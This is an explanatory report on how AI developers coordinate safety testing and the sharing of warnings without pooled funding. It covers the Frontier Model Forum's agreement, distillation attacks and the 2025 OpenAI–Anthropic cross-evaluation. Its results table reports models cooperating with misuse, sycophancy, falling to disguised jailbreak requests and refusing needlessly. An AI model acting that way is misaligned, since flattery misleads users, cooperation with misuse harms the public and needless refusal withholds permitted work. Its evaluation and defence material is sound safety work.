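# Joint Industry Bodies for AI Safety Evaluation and Incident Response Without Pooled Funding

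## What a coordinating body can do when its members keep their own budgets

A coordinating body for AI safety is an organisation or standing arrangement through which independent AI companies test models, exchange warnings or respond to incidents together. Its members are mostly frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They compete for customers, staff and computing power. Each pays its own safety researchers and makes its own decisions, including whether to release, delay or withdraw a model.

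People who work on AI security want more of this cooperation. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) consulted more than 20 leaders and specialists from industry, government and civil society. The participants ranked information and incident sharing second in importance, behind a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI systems. It came sixth for cost-effectiveness.

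### Dues and budgets

A body without pooled funding still needs some money to convene its members, maintain its rules and run a secure channel for sharing warnings. A small permanent staff, the secretariat, usually does this work, and members pay dues to support it. Pooled funding, by contrast, is a common budget for the joint work itself, such as testing, research and the engineers who contain an incident.

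The economist Mancur Olson made nearly the same distinction in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He separated the direct cost of producing something a group wants from the cost of organising the group, which included communication, bargaining and staffing any formal organisation. In the bodies discussed here, dues cover the organising costs and each member pays the direct costs from its own budget.

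In practice, coordinating bodies vary in how much their members pool. At one end, two companies agree to test each other's models, with no office or shared account. Next comes a secretariat funded by dues, then an arrangement in which members lend staff to a joint team or contribute money to a single project. A jointly owned laboratory with its own testers and computers would be at the far end. One body can also combine several of these arrangements, for example by running its warning channel on dues and paying for outside research from a separate fund.

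*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) separates pooling computing power from joint testing, sharing information about incidents and methods, common standards, and agreements to pause development. Felstead supports pooling because it allows faster and more intensive testing and helps smaller developers that cannot afford much testing of their own. A body that does not pool computing power probably gives up these benefits.

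### Sharing, reporting and responding

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes the three activities in its title, whose names people often use interchangeably, and compares them along four dimensions. The Forum is an industry non-profit whose member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share safety information.

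| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Ongoing | After an incident, within a set window | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
| Direction | Many ways at once | One way, usually from company to authority | Depends on the case |
| Purpose | Learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containment and repair |
| Actors | Industry, researchers, government | Regulators and oversight bodies | Internal teams and affected parties |

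Suppose a developer discovers that a certain phrasing gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Warning the other developers is information sharing. If someone then uses the phrasing to cause a kind of harm defined in law, notifying the designated authority is incident reporting. Blocking the accounts involved and repairing the filter is incident response.

A coordinating body has its largest role in the first of these activities. Reporting is usually a legal duty, and reports go to a public authority. In slides under the same title (2026) for a workshop at NIST, the US standards institute, the Forum added that it takes no part in mandatory reporting. Response falls mainly to the technical, legal and security teams of the company concerned, and outside lawyers, forensic consultants or government agencies join them in serious cases. A coordinating body can help them prepare, with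 playbooks, rehearsed procedures and phone numbers that are answered at night, but it rarely has staff of its own to lend.

The three can also interfere with each other. Near-misses and odd signals often don't meet any legal definition of an incident, so they may surface only in a voluntary channel. The Frontier Model Forum argues that companies will rationally say less in that channel if joining it could trigger a duty to report. That is plausible, but the Forum's members are the companies that would have to report, so they have their own reasons to prefer narrow definitions and long deadlines.

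### Testing a model for danger

Much of the work these bodies coordinate is safety evaluation, the structured testing of whether an AI model can do something dangerous, whether it tends to, and whether its safeguards hold. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) organises the field by what testers measure, how they measure it and how the measurements feed into wider decisions. To test for biological risk, for instance, evaluators might assemble questions about handling pathogens, run the model on them many times with the tools a misuser would have, and compare its scores with those of human experts.

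Developers can also compare a new model with other models, which the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes as a relative capability assessment. If the new model consistently scores lower on biology benchmarks than one that developers have already examined, they can infer something about its relative risk without assessing it from scratch.

Grey and Segerie warn that benchmarks often fail to establish the upper limit of what a model can do or to predict how it will behave in use, so a good score is weaker evidence than it looks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* notes substantial differences in method, purpose and terminology among companies' tests, so two developers can both announce that a model passed and mean different things.

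In cross-evaluation, one developer runs its own safety tests on another developer's model. One reason to do this is that an outside team may catch problems the model's own developer has stopped noticing. But the company that built the model still decides what to do about the results.

### Why companies hold back

Olson disputed the common assumption that people with a shared interest will act on it. He was concerned with collective goods, which benefit everyone in a group once anyone has provided them. A member who pays for more of such a good gets only part of the benefit, and so stops paying before the group has as much as it would like. Members can also free ride, benefiting from a joint effort without contributing to it. In a large group, Olson argued, rational members will provide nothing unless someone coerces them or uses a "selective incentive", a reward or penalty that depends on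 whether each member contributes.

Small groups are harder to predict, and frontier developers are a small group. Olson called a group privileged if at least one member gains so much from the collective good that it would pay the whole cost alone. In an intermediate group, no member would do that, but the group is small enough that members notice when one stops contributing. Olson thought the theory could not settle whether such a group would provide the good, but that providing it would take some coordination.

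For most purposes, half a dozen frontier developers look like what Olson called an intermediate group. They may occasionally be a privileged group, because a company with a great deal to lose from a public backlash against AI might build a set of safety tests at its own expense and give it to everyone. The drawback is that the smaller members get more than they would have bought for themselves and have no reason to add to it, which Olson called the "exploitation" of the great by the small.

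Olson showed that a voluntary group provides the right amount of a collective good only if each member bears the same share of any additional cost as it receives of the additional benefit. A common budget can at least aim for that split. When each company pays for its own work, a company that runs an expensive test for everyone's benefit bears the whole cost but gets only a fraction of the gain, so one should expect too little joint testing even if all the members mean well.

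Rivalry among the members also complicates coordination. Olson observed that firms want their competitors gone when they seek higher prices, but the same firms welcome every ally when they seek a lower tax. Sharing a safety warning is mostly like seeking a lower tax, since a competitor can learn of a flaw without leaving less knowledge for anyone else. But the warning may also reveal how a company trains its models, or that its safeguards failed, and a competitor's sales team can use that. Felstead fears that such rivalry, left alone, will turn into a race to the bottom on safety.

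### Six firms with one finding each

In an invented example, six firms each make one safety finding per round of perhaps three months. A firm that shares its finding loses 2 units of value, through staff time and any advantage it gives competitors, and each of the other five firms gains 1. If all six share, each gains 5 and loses 2, for a net gain of 3 per round.

In a single round, every firm does better by keeping quiet, because it saves the 2 and still receives whatever the others send. If all six keep quiet, they all get nothing. This is a prisoner's dilemma with many players, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives as the structure of Olson's problem.

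Now let the rounds continue without end, and suppose that the other firms permanently cut off anyone who withholds. A firm that withholds gets 5 once and 0 from then on. Whether that is tempting depends on the discount factor, δ, which is the weight a firm gives to a payoff one round from now compared with the same payoff today. Sharing for ever is worth

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3 / (1 − δ)

and this is at least 5 when δ is at least 0.4. A firm has only to value the next round at 40% of the present one, which is not much patience to ask.

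If the cost of sharing rises to 4.5 and everything else stays the same, each firm nets 0.5 per round. Sharing forever is then worth 0.5 / (1 − δ), and δ must be at least 0.9 for sharing to be sustained. In general, the threshold for δ is the cost of sharing divided by the 5 that a firm receives from the others, so sharing can't be sustained at a cost above 5, however patient the firms are.

A firm risks the most when it shares embarrassing findings. It risks little by passing on a trick that outsiders have discovered and that works on everyone's models, but news that its own safeguards failed for a month could bring lawsuits, lost contracts and a call from a regulator. So a channel may carry plenty of findings like the first and almost none like the second, and no one could tell from the volume of traffic. Embarrassing findings might still circulate if they were also far more useful to the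 other firms and all six had them to trade, because the threshold for sharing depends on the harm relative to the benefit.

A coordinating body can reduce the risk to members who send warnings without spending much. It can remove the sender's name, restrict what recipients may do with a warning, or obtain legal protection for senders. The Forum observes that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. In the example, the risk to the sender includes all three.

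The example is too optimistic, partly because it assumes that the other firms always notice when one withholds a finding. Often they could not, because nobody else knows that the finding exists, and a firm that sends nothing may have found nothing. If the others catch a withholding firm only half the time, the thresholds rise from 0.4 to about 0.57 for the cheap finding and from 0.9 to about 0.95 for the costly one. If they catch it one time in five, the thresholds rise to about 0.77 and 0.98.

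The firms are also identical, unlike real developers. A leading firm that already knows half of what the others send would receive 2.5 per round instead of 5. With the cost of sharing back at 2, its threshold would be 0.8, twice that of the rest. It would therefore have the least reason to stay, even though it has the most to teach, whereas Olson expected the largest member to carry the others. The leader may keep sharing if it wants its competitors to be safe, because their accidents would hurt it too, but it may leave if it only wants their information.

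Expelling a member also reduces what each of the other five receives, from 5 to 4. If findings are cheap, they still gain 2 per round. If findings are costly, they lose 0.5 per round, and the exchange is no longer worthwhile. Members who foresee this will be tempted to forgive, and a firm that expects forgiveness has little to fear from withholding findings.

### Who runs the body

Somebody has to track who contributes, keep members' information confidential and decide when to exclude a member. *Modes of Network Governance* (Provan and Kenis, 2008) distinguishes three ways of arranging this among three or more legally independent organisations that pursue a common goal alongside their own goals.

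The members can run the network themselves, without a separate office, by meeting and sharing the administrative work. One member can instead act as lead organisation and coordinate the main decisions. It may pay for the administration itself, collect contributions or seek outside grants. The members, or sometimes a government, can also set up a separate organisation solely to govern the network. This can be a single person, or an office with a director, a staff and a board on which members sit. According to Provan and Kenis, the success of each form depends on four conditions.

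| Form | Trust among members | Number of members | Agreement on goals | Need for skills at network level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run by the members | Widespread | Few | High | Low |
| Run by a lead member | Thin, centred on the leader | Moderate | Moderately low | Moderate |
| Run by a separate body | Moderate | Moderate to many | Moderately high | High |

One account of network governance puts the limit for self-management at roughly six to eight organisations, with the caution that no exact number is correct. A group of frontier developers could just about fit within that limit, but its other traits suggest a different arrangement. Members that compete this hard are unlikely to trust each other widely, and the work requires skills that no member would supply for the rest, such as running secure channels or advising on competition law. In theory, having a lead member works better when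 trust is low, since the others need to trust only the leader. Among AI developers, though, the leader would be a competitor holding damaging information about the others. A separate secretariat is the natural alternative, but on this account it works best where trust and agreement are at least moderate.

When members govern together, a few of them tend to do most of the work and tire of it. A separate body is more efficient, but members may come to see it as a bureaucracy, and its staff have less time to build cooperation inside the network when they are representing it to governments and funders. Provan and Kenis expect networks to move from governing together towards relying on a lead member or a separate body, and seldom to move back.

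These are propositions that Provan and Kenis drew from earlier research and their own observation of networks, many of them in health and social services. They acknowledged that nobody had yet studied the strains empirically. *Modes of Network Governance Revisited*, a later review of the empirical work citing them, found an established research agenda that still needed more theory and testing. The review does not deal specifically with companies that could severely damage one another's quarterly results by leaking a document.

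### Authority without money

Coordinating authority is a body's ability to get its members to do what they would not have done alone. A body that pays for its members' work can draw this authority from its power to stop paying, but a body that does not pay must find another source.

Convening meetings is the least demanding of a coordinating body's powers. A secretariat that sets a date and an agenda and brings the right engineers together spares members some of the organising work that Olson identified as an obstacle to collective action. Meetings can help willing members agree on a plan, but they do little to change the mind of a company that has considered the plan and dislikes it.

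Controlling access gives the body more influence because it creates a selective incentive. The body can reserve its warnings, test sets or seat at meetings with officials for members who follow the rules. The strength of this incentive depends on what a member would lose by being excluded, and the example of the six firms suggests that a leading developer may not lose much.

Members can reciprocate without an organisation, as when one warns another in March and receives a warning in return in June. A coordinating body strengthens this reciprocity by keeping count of what each member contributes. Olson noted that a group can make each member's contribution more visible to the others, but he knew of no group that had done much of this beyond improving information.

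A developer that breaks a promise or refuses to join may damage its reputation with customers, journalists and its own employees, but only if they know about it. A body that keeps its exchanges secret so that members will speak freely therefore loses most of its ability to embarrass them. One channel probably cannot work well for both candid discussion and public pressure.

Finally, governments, insurers and customers can press developers to join the body and follow its rules. A legislature can make membership compulsory, or treat compliance with the body's rules as compliance with the law. With such support, an industry group may become a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that sets rules for its members and checks whether they follow them, although some of these organisations have no legal powers. An insurer can charge more to a developer that skips the common tests, and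 a large customer can require those tests in its contracts. Gekker and colleagues suggest similar measures for partnerships between governments and AI companies, including purchasing commitments and deployment permission tied to verified levels of security, and legal safe harbours for companies that follow verified best practice. The same measures could support an industry body if a government, insurer or customer agreed to rely on its judgement of who had met the standard. Any that agreed would probably want a say in what the standard is.

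## The Frontier Model Forum and its information-sharing agreement

The Frontier Model Forum has a separate secretariat funded by dues, while each member keeps its own safety budget. This is the structure that theory would suggest for half a dozen wary competitors. Since March 2025, members have also had an agreement for exchanging warnings about their models. The Forum has published a fair amount about the rules of that exchange but very little about what members share.

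### Members and directors

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023 and named Chris Meserole as its executive director three months later. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications* page, which also lists its announcements, showed no new members since then. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* noted in the summer of 2026 that the members did not include SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, or any start-ups or smaller developers.

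A company can join the Frontier Model Forum without leading the field. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months, a threshold it chose to let in more companies. The leading Chinese developers would probably pass this test. Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that foreign models trail American ones by only four to six months, according to Just Security.

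The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists the other conditions, which are more demanding. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for evaluating and reducing those risks, and show that its safety reviews can delay or suspend a release. It must also support outside testing and independent research, take part in the Forum's workshops and activities, and commit to funding the Forum's safety work for at least three years.

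These rules govern entry, but they neither require members to share warnings nor state grounds for expulsion. A member that withholds its findings can keep paying dues, attending workshops and reading what the others send. In the example of the six firms, the exchange lasted because the firms cut off anyone who withheld information, but the Forum has published no such rule.

The Forum is a 501(c)(6), a US tax category for business associations, and it does not lobby. Its first tax filing, reproduced on the website Siviq, describes a single class of voting members, each of which can appoint one director. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report* for 2024–2025 lists six directors, one from each company. At least four work in policy or public affairs, including Anthropic's head of global affairs and OpenAI's head of national security policy. In the first year, each company's director spent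 about an hour a week on Forum work.

Giving each member company one board seat is sensible among rivals, because no company can use its size to take over the secretariat. But it leaves the executive director in a weak position if a member behaves badly. Meserole can call a meeting or circulate a draft. To rebuke a member publicly, he would have to criticize a company that sits on the board he answers to, and the published board has no outside directors to back him.

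### Dues and legal fees

Membership fees fund the Frontier Model Forum. They came to $2.0 million in its first fiscal year, from July 2023 to June 2024, and the Forum spent $1.03 million of that. It reported operating revenue of $3.0 million for fiscal 2025. Both totals are consistent with a flat fee of $500,000, paid by four companies in the first year and six in the second, but this is a guess because the accounts do not break down fees by member.

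The first filing, as reproduced by Siviq, gives the number of employees as one, presumably Meserole. It also mentions another hire in March 2024, who seems to be missing from the count. Legal fees came to $202,278, about a fifth of all spending and two and a half times the combined salaries of all staff below the executive director. That is a large bill for a new organisation with hardly any employees, but competitors need lawyers to advise them on what antitrust law allows them to say to each other.

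The Forum is tiny compared with its members. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a memo from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), cites Epoch AI data that put OpenAI and Anthropic's combined spending on computing power for research and development at more than $18 billion since 2024. That is about 6,000 times the Forum's revenue for fiscal 2025.

The dues mostly pay for meetings and documents. For example, a working group on biological risk brings together members' staff and outside biosafety experts about every two months. It has helped the Forum produce papers on where to set a danger threshold for biology and on which test results companies should publish, show only to trusted experts, or keep private. These are organising costs in Olson's sense. The larger expense is the time members' engineers spend testing models and repairing them after a warning, which does not appear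 in the Forum's accounts. The $3.0 million therefore understates what the companies put into the joint effort, by an amount that no outsider can estimate.

### The AI Safety Fund

The AI Safety Fund, which is separate from the dues, does count as pooled funding. The four founding companies and several philanthropic donors set it up in late 2023 with about $12 million for AI safety research. The Frontier Model Forum lists the philanthropic donors as Schmidt Sciences, Jaan Tallinn, and the Packard and McGovern foundations.

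The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round, for work on biosafety tests, methods for assessing dangerous capabilities and ways to spot deceptive behaviour by AI. The second round, in November 2025, gave more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients working on biosecurity, cybersecurity, the evaluation of AI agents and synthetic content. The Forum puts the total at more than $10 million, so it presumably counts some awards outside the two rounds.

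One grantee, SecureBio, built the Virology Capabilities Test, which measures how well a model can help someone troubleshoot experiments on viruses. The test has 322 questions, many with original micrographs and photographs. Another grantee, Nemesys Insights, wrote about 1,000 prompts on bacterial threats and withheld them pending a review of whether releasing them would be dangerous.

SecureBio's test is a collective good of the kind Olson thought groups would underfund. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use it, whether or not they helped pay for it. Amazon and Meta, which joined the Forum after the fund began, are not listed as donors but can still run the test. The fund addressed the risk of underfunding partly by finding donors that had no models to sell, and so had no reason to resent competitors using the test without paying.

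The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed the fund at first. In June 2025 it announced that it was winding down, and the Forum took over. The fund survived the change but became less independent, because Meridian had separated the companies from the people writing tests for their models. A researcher whose test might embarrass a member now applies to an office that the member helps to oversee. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks. If it has allocated more than $10 million of the $12 million, it can't fund many of these projects unless donors give again.

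### How the agreement works

The information-sharing agreement took about a year to prepare. The Forum worked with members' experts and lawyers to settle what the companies could tell one another and to put legal protections in place. It also practised with published material, helping to notify the right researchers at other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards) and when OpenAI published its threat reports. In March 2025 the Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reported that every member had signed.

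Take again the developer that discovers a phrasing which gets its model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Before it can use the channel, the finding has to fall into one of three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that compromise the safety, security or intended working of a frontier model. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in a model's training data.
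- **Threats** are attempts to get unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might pass on the identity of a suspected attacker, the route of an attack or a technical trace that it left.
- **Capabilities of concern** are things a model can do that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping with biological weapons, attacking computer networks or acting autonomously.

The nerve-agent phrasing is a vulnerability, so the developer may share it under the agreement. Sharing is voluntary, and the Forum describes the agreement as enabling members to share. A company that finds the phrasing and fixes its own model without telling anyone doesn't break any published rule.

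Developers send warnings through a confidential, members-only channel. The Frontier Model Forum says that its legal and technical arrangements protect intellectual property and keep the exchange within antitrust law, though it describes them only in general terms. Much of the protection probably comes from limits on what recipients may do with the information. The Forum's May 2026 brief lists nine permitted uses.

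| Permitted use | What a recipient may do with the information |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of threats and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Guide safety-specific training, for example by generating data to close known safety gaps |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures for particular threats |
| Model evaluations | Design benchmarks and adversarial tests for safety and security |
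| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known methods of attack |
| Safety research | Advance research that supports responsible development and independent evaluation |
| Safety guidance | Inform internal policies, governance and compliance on safety and security |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Get better at noticing odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair flaws in its own systems |

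A recipient of the nerve-agent phrasing could therefore try it on its own model, train the model to refuse it, add it to a test set and watch for customers who type it. Its sales team could not tell customers that a competitor's filter had failed. For a jailbreak, it is fairly clear which uses are permitted and which are forbidden.

Safety and commercial uses are much harder to separate for information about capabilities of concern. Suppose a member warns the others that its new model can find unknown flaws in web browsers, and explains how its testers elicited the ability. Recipients may use the explanation to design a test, but it could also help their engineers build a model with the same ability, which is commercially valuable as well as dangerous. The agreement prohibits that second use, but the sender cannot inspect a competitor's training runs to check compliance. A cautious company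 would therefore send the warning without the explanation.

### What members have shared

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had shared information covered by the agreement, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to develop guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts, which are questions about biology or computer security that either an honest researcher or an attacker might ask. In May the Forum called the first year's results promising and said the exchange had led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies.

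Sharing information plausibly gives companies at least a modest benefit. A company that receives a collection of working jailbreaks can test them on its own model the same day and patch whatever gets through, without having to discover every jailbreak itself.

Outsiders cannot tell how much more than this the channel has carried. The Forum gave no figures in either update for the number of warnings, the companies that sent them or the time between a discovery and a warning. It has not published the text of the agreement, so outsiders cannot tell whether a member may ignore another's request for details, whether recipients have to report back on what they fixed, or what would happen to a company that misused a finding. The public also has no way of learning whether a member has ever refused to share something important.

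The Forum could answer some of this without revealing secrets, for instance by publishing how many of the six companies sent at least one warning each quarter. That count would not show whether the warnings included embarrassing findings. To check that, an independent reviewer would need to read a sample of the warnings in confidence and compare it with what the companies knew at the time.

The Forum's 2023 mandate also covered sharing with governments, but the record of that is even thinner. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, given to a subcommittee of the House of Representatives in June 2026, Meserole (2026) argued that the hacking abilities of the newest models had followed a trend visible for nearly two years. In early 2025, for example, researchers had forecast that the best scores on a software engineering benchmark would rise from about 60% to 87% by early 2026. The leading models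 scored around 80% at the start of 2026, and Anthropic's Mythos then reached 93%. He said that if policymakers were caught off guard, it should serve as a wake-up call.

Meserole proposed strengthening existing channels, including the Forum's own and many developers' voluntary channels with the US government, because building on trusted relationships is faster than creating new institutions. He asked that those using the channels prioritise useful signals over volume, and that the government clarify what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He also asked when information that companies volunteer to government agencies might become public.

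This advice is reasonable but awkward given the Forum's history. If officials missed a trend that was plain to its member companies, then nearly three years of public papers had failed to make them aware of it. A month before the hearing, the Forum still said it was exploring direct sharing with government.

### Sharing against distillation

In April 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported the best-known use of the channel: the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation. Distillation trains a "student" model on the answers of a "teacher" model. Developers often use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 brief, *Adversarial Distillation*, applies the word "adversarial" to copying by outsiders with covert or indirect access,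 often in breach of the teacher's terms of use. The Forum treats this as a safety problem because the student can acquire the teacher's abilities without its safeguards.

A copier might have the teacher solve thousands of hard problems and write out its reasoning, then train the student on the results. Or it might have the teacher grade other answers and explain each mark, which reveals how the teacher judges quality. Ordinary customers make the same kinds of requests, so a single request isn't proof of copying. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the example of a prompt that asks for expert data analysis with complete reasoning. The prompt looks harmless on its own but becomes suspicious when variations on it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

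Anthropic said that three Chinese developers had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. Google Cloud described one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that seemed designed to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English, and said that its systems had recognised the attack in real time. According to the Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI told a House committee in a memo that DeepSeek was using new, disguised methods to get past OpenAI's defences. Anthropic's figures cover three campaigns and Google's only one, so they do not show which company suffered most.

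The companies have said little about what they exchanged in April. News of the sharing came from unnamed people familiar with the matter, although *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, treated it as a public announcement. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to The Star's *US tech giants unite to combat model copying in China* (2026).

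Anthropic had already said in February that it was giving technical indicators to other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities. In some cases, industry partners who had seen the same actors on their own platforms had helped it identify a culprit. It also relied on clues such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and synchronised timing.

Such clues are more useful when companies combine them. Anthropic found that copiers buy access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Suppose one company links 400 of its accounts to a single reseller through a payment method. A second company may have 300 customers who use the same method, none of whom looked suspicious individually. If the first company shares what it found, the second can examine all 300 together.

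Just Security reports that the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, has suggested that companies could also share hashed prompts. A hash is a string of characters computed from a text, and two companies can compare hashes to find out whether they received the same prompt without showing it to each other. However, an ordinary hash changes completely if a single word changes, so it would miss the variations that Anthropic described. Catching those would require looser matching, which may reveal more about what customers typed.

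The cooperation seems to have stopped at detection. In his spoken testimony, quoted by Just Security, Meserole said antitrust law had made members cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation, and that they "have not had a conversation about how to counter it". One company could presumably tell another that a group of accounts looked suspicious, but the members had not discussed any joint response, such as temporarily limiting access to new models.

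Even so, members had reasons to be open about distillation that would not apply to their own failures. The culprits were outsiders, and the company reporting them appeared as the victim. All the American developers stood to lose customers to cheap copies. US officials estimated the lost profit at billions of dollars a year, according to a person who described the findings to Bloomberg. The developers' position resembled Olson's example of firms that want a lower tax and welcome every ally. Publicity could also help the company that reported the distillation. Anthropic used its findings to argue for export controls on chips, which it already supported.

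In the six-firm example, these conditions mean that a firm loses little by sharing. If it loses 0.5 units instead of 2, and still receives 5 from the others, sharing lasts as long as each firm values the next round at least a tenth as much as the present one, which almost any company does. Real companies do risk something by sharing. A company that reports 24,000 fraudulent accounts also admits that it let them in, and FDD warned that sharing large amounts of user data could bring prosecutions. But a company would lose far more by telling competitors that its own safeguards had been down for a month. The distillation case is therefore good evidence that the channel works when members' interests coincide, but it gives little indication of what they would do otherwise.

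### Enforcement and the case for a narrow scope

IAPS doubts that detecting distillation will do much to stop it. The companies responsible presumably knew they were breaking the terms of service and went ahead because they risked little compared with the value of what they took. They also adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours. When a member closes an account, the reseller opens another. IAPS therefore wants the US government to consider trade restrictions and sanctions. It also suggests a common defence framework under NIST, partly to replace what it calls ad hoc sharing among developers with a permanent arrangement.

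Later events give these doubts some support. Just Security reported in the summer of 2026 that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop its own Kimi K3. If he was right, one of the three companies that Anthropic named in February was still copying Anthropic's models after the sharing began. The exchange may still have made copying slower or more expensive, but no one has published evidence on whether it did.

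The Trump administration proposed a government-led centre for sharing information about AI threats in July 2025, but in February 2026 a senior official at the US cybersecurity agency said there was no timeline for setting it up, according to FDD. In the meantime, the Forum's channel operated without a government partner that could impose penalties.

The Forum would also have difficulty enforcing the agreement among its members because its incentives are mild. A member that contributes nothing might lose the goodwill of its peers if they noticed. Expulsion would be a stronger threat, but the Forum has never announced one, and expelling a member would deprive it of perhaps a sixth of its dues as well as that member's findings.

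The Frontier Model Forum defends the agreement's narrow scope as a deliberate choice. It argues that focusing on a few risks brings together the teams building defences against them and gives those teams information they can act on, so they keep taking part. Under a vague mandate, participants may receive too many reports without context, and an important warning may be missed because nobody is responsible for receiving it.

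Fixed categories suit a body that depends on goodwill, partly because a company's lawyers can approve a type of disclosure once instead of reviewing it each time an engineer wants to call a counterpart. This makes sharing easier, which matters more to a voluntary exchange than almost anything else the secretariat controls.

The agreement is meant to address severe risks, so its narrow scope leaves out many harms that AI products cause, such as ordinary fraud. Its categories do seem to cover a member's worst failures. A company could report a month-long hole in its safeguards, for example, because that is a flaw that compromises a model's safety. But reporting is voluntary, so the company could also say nothing, however narrow the categories are.

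The exchange also leaves out companies that aren't members. A jailbreak that works on the six members' models may well work on a seventh company's, but that company gets no warning. In February 2026 the Frontier Model Forum said it intended to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier developers. New participants would contribute their own findings, but each would also be another competitor that could misuse a warning. In May the Forum was still working on the expansion, and it named only its six members as participants in the exchange.

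## OpenAI and Anthropic testing each other's models

Members of the Frontier Model Forum decide what to tell one another about their models. Cross-evaluation takes away part of that choice, because a competitor runs the tests and sees the results. OpenAI and Anthropic tried it in the summer of 2025, without a secretariat or pooled funding. Early in 2026 their lawyers reportedly worked on a binding agreement for more testing, but it is unclear whether the companies signed it.

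### The 2025 exercise

OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in early summer 2025 and published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025). Anthropic tested OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and reported the results in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025). o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Each company also ran its tests on its own models for comparison. Newer models have since replaced all six, so the results are now mainly useful as evidence of how well the method worked.

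Each company used the other's public API, which lets outside software send prompts to a model. Both relaxed some of the safety filters around the models because the filters would have blocked many of the test prompts, so the results describe the models without all their usual protection. OpenAI's researchers could read and quote the Claude models' written reasoning, but Anthropic had to leave out any test that relied on seeing a model's private reasoning.

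Each company chose its own tests, mostly ones it already used internally, and supplied its own researchers and software. Neither has published what the exercise cost or who paid for the API use. Each wrote a report on the other's models, and they exchanged results before publication to avoid serious misunderstandings. Neither report mentions a right to block a finding, and Anthropic's included some findings unflattering to OpenAI.

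### What the tests found

| Test | Tester | Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping a hidden password secret | OpenAI | Perfect scores | Perfect score for o3 |
| Factual questions without web access | OpenAI | Refused as many as 70% | Refused far fewer, with more right answers and more wrong ones |
| Harmful requests in disguise | OpenAI | Scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly weaker than the reasoning models |
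| Cooperation with misuse | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 cautious, Opus 4 less so | o3 cautious, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperative |
| Needless refusals in extreme scenarios | Anthropic | Under 1% for Sonnet 4 | About 4% for o3 |
| Sycophancy (excessive agreement and praise) | Anthropic | Present in both, with severe cases common in Opus 4 | Present in all, but a lesser problem in o3 |

Refusal rates on factual questions don't show on their own which model is better. On one set of short questions, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right to wrong answers. In an invented example, two models are each right half the time when they answer. One refuses 70 questions out of 100 and gets 15 right and 15 wrong. The other refuses 10 and gets 45 right and 45 wrong. The first is better if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good, and the second is better if it does less.

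OpenAI took the refusals as a sign that the Claude models were aware of their own uncertainty. This is only partly convincing, because a model that declined to answer mainly when it was likely to be wrong should have been more accurate on the remaining questions than a model that answered nearly everything, unless it had less knowledge to begin with. The test also barred web browsing, although such questions were almost trivial for current models that could browse.

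For the disguised requests, OpenAI took 60 questions that its policies forbid a model to answer and put each in about 20 forms, such as by translating it or adding distracting instructions. The score measured how well a model resisted the most harmful tenth of the attempts. The Claude models were most vulnerable to harmful requests phrased as questions about the past.

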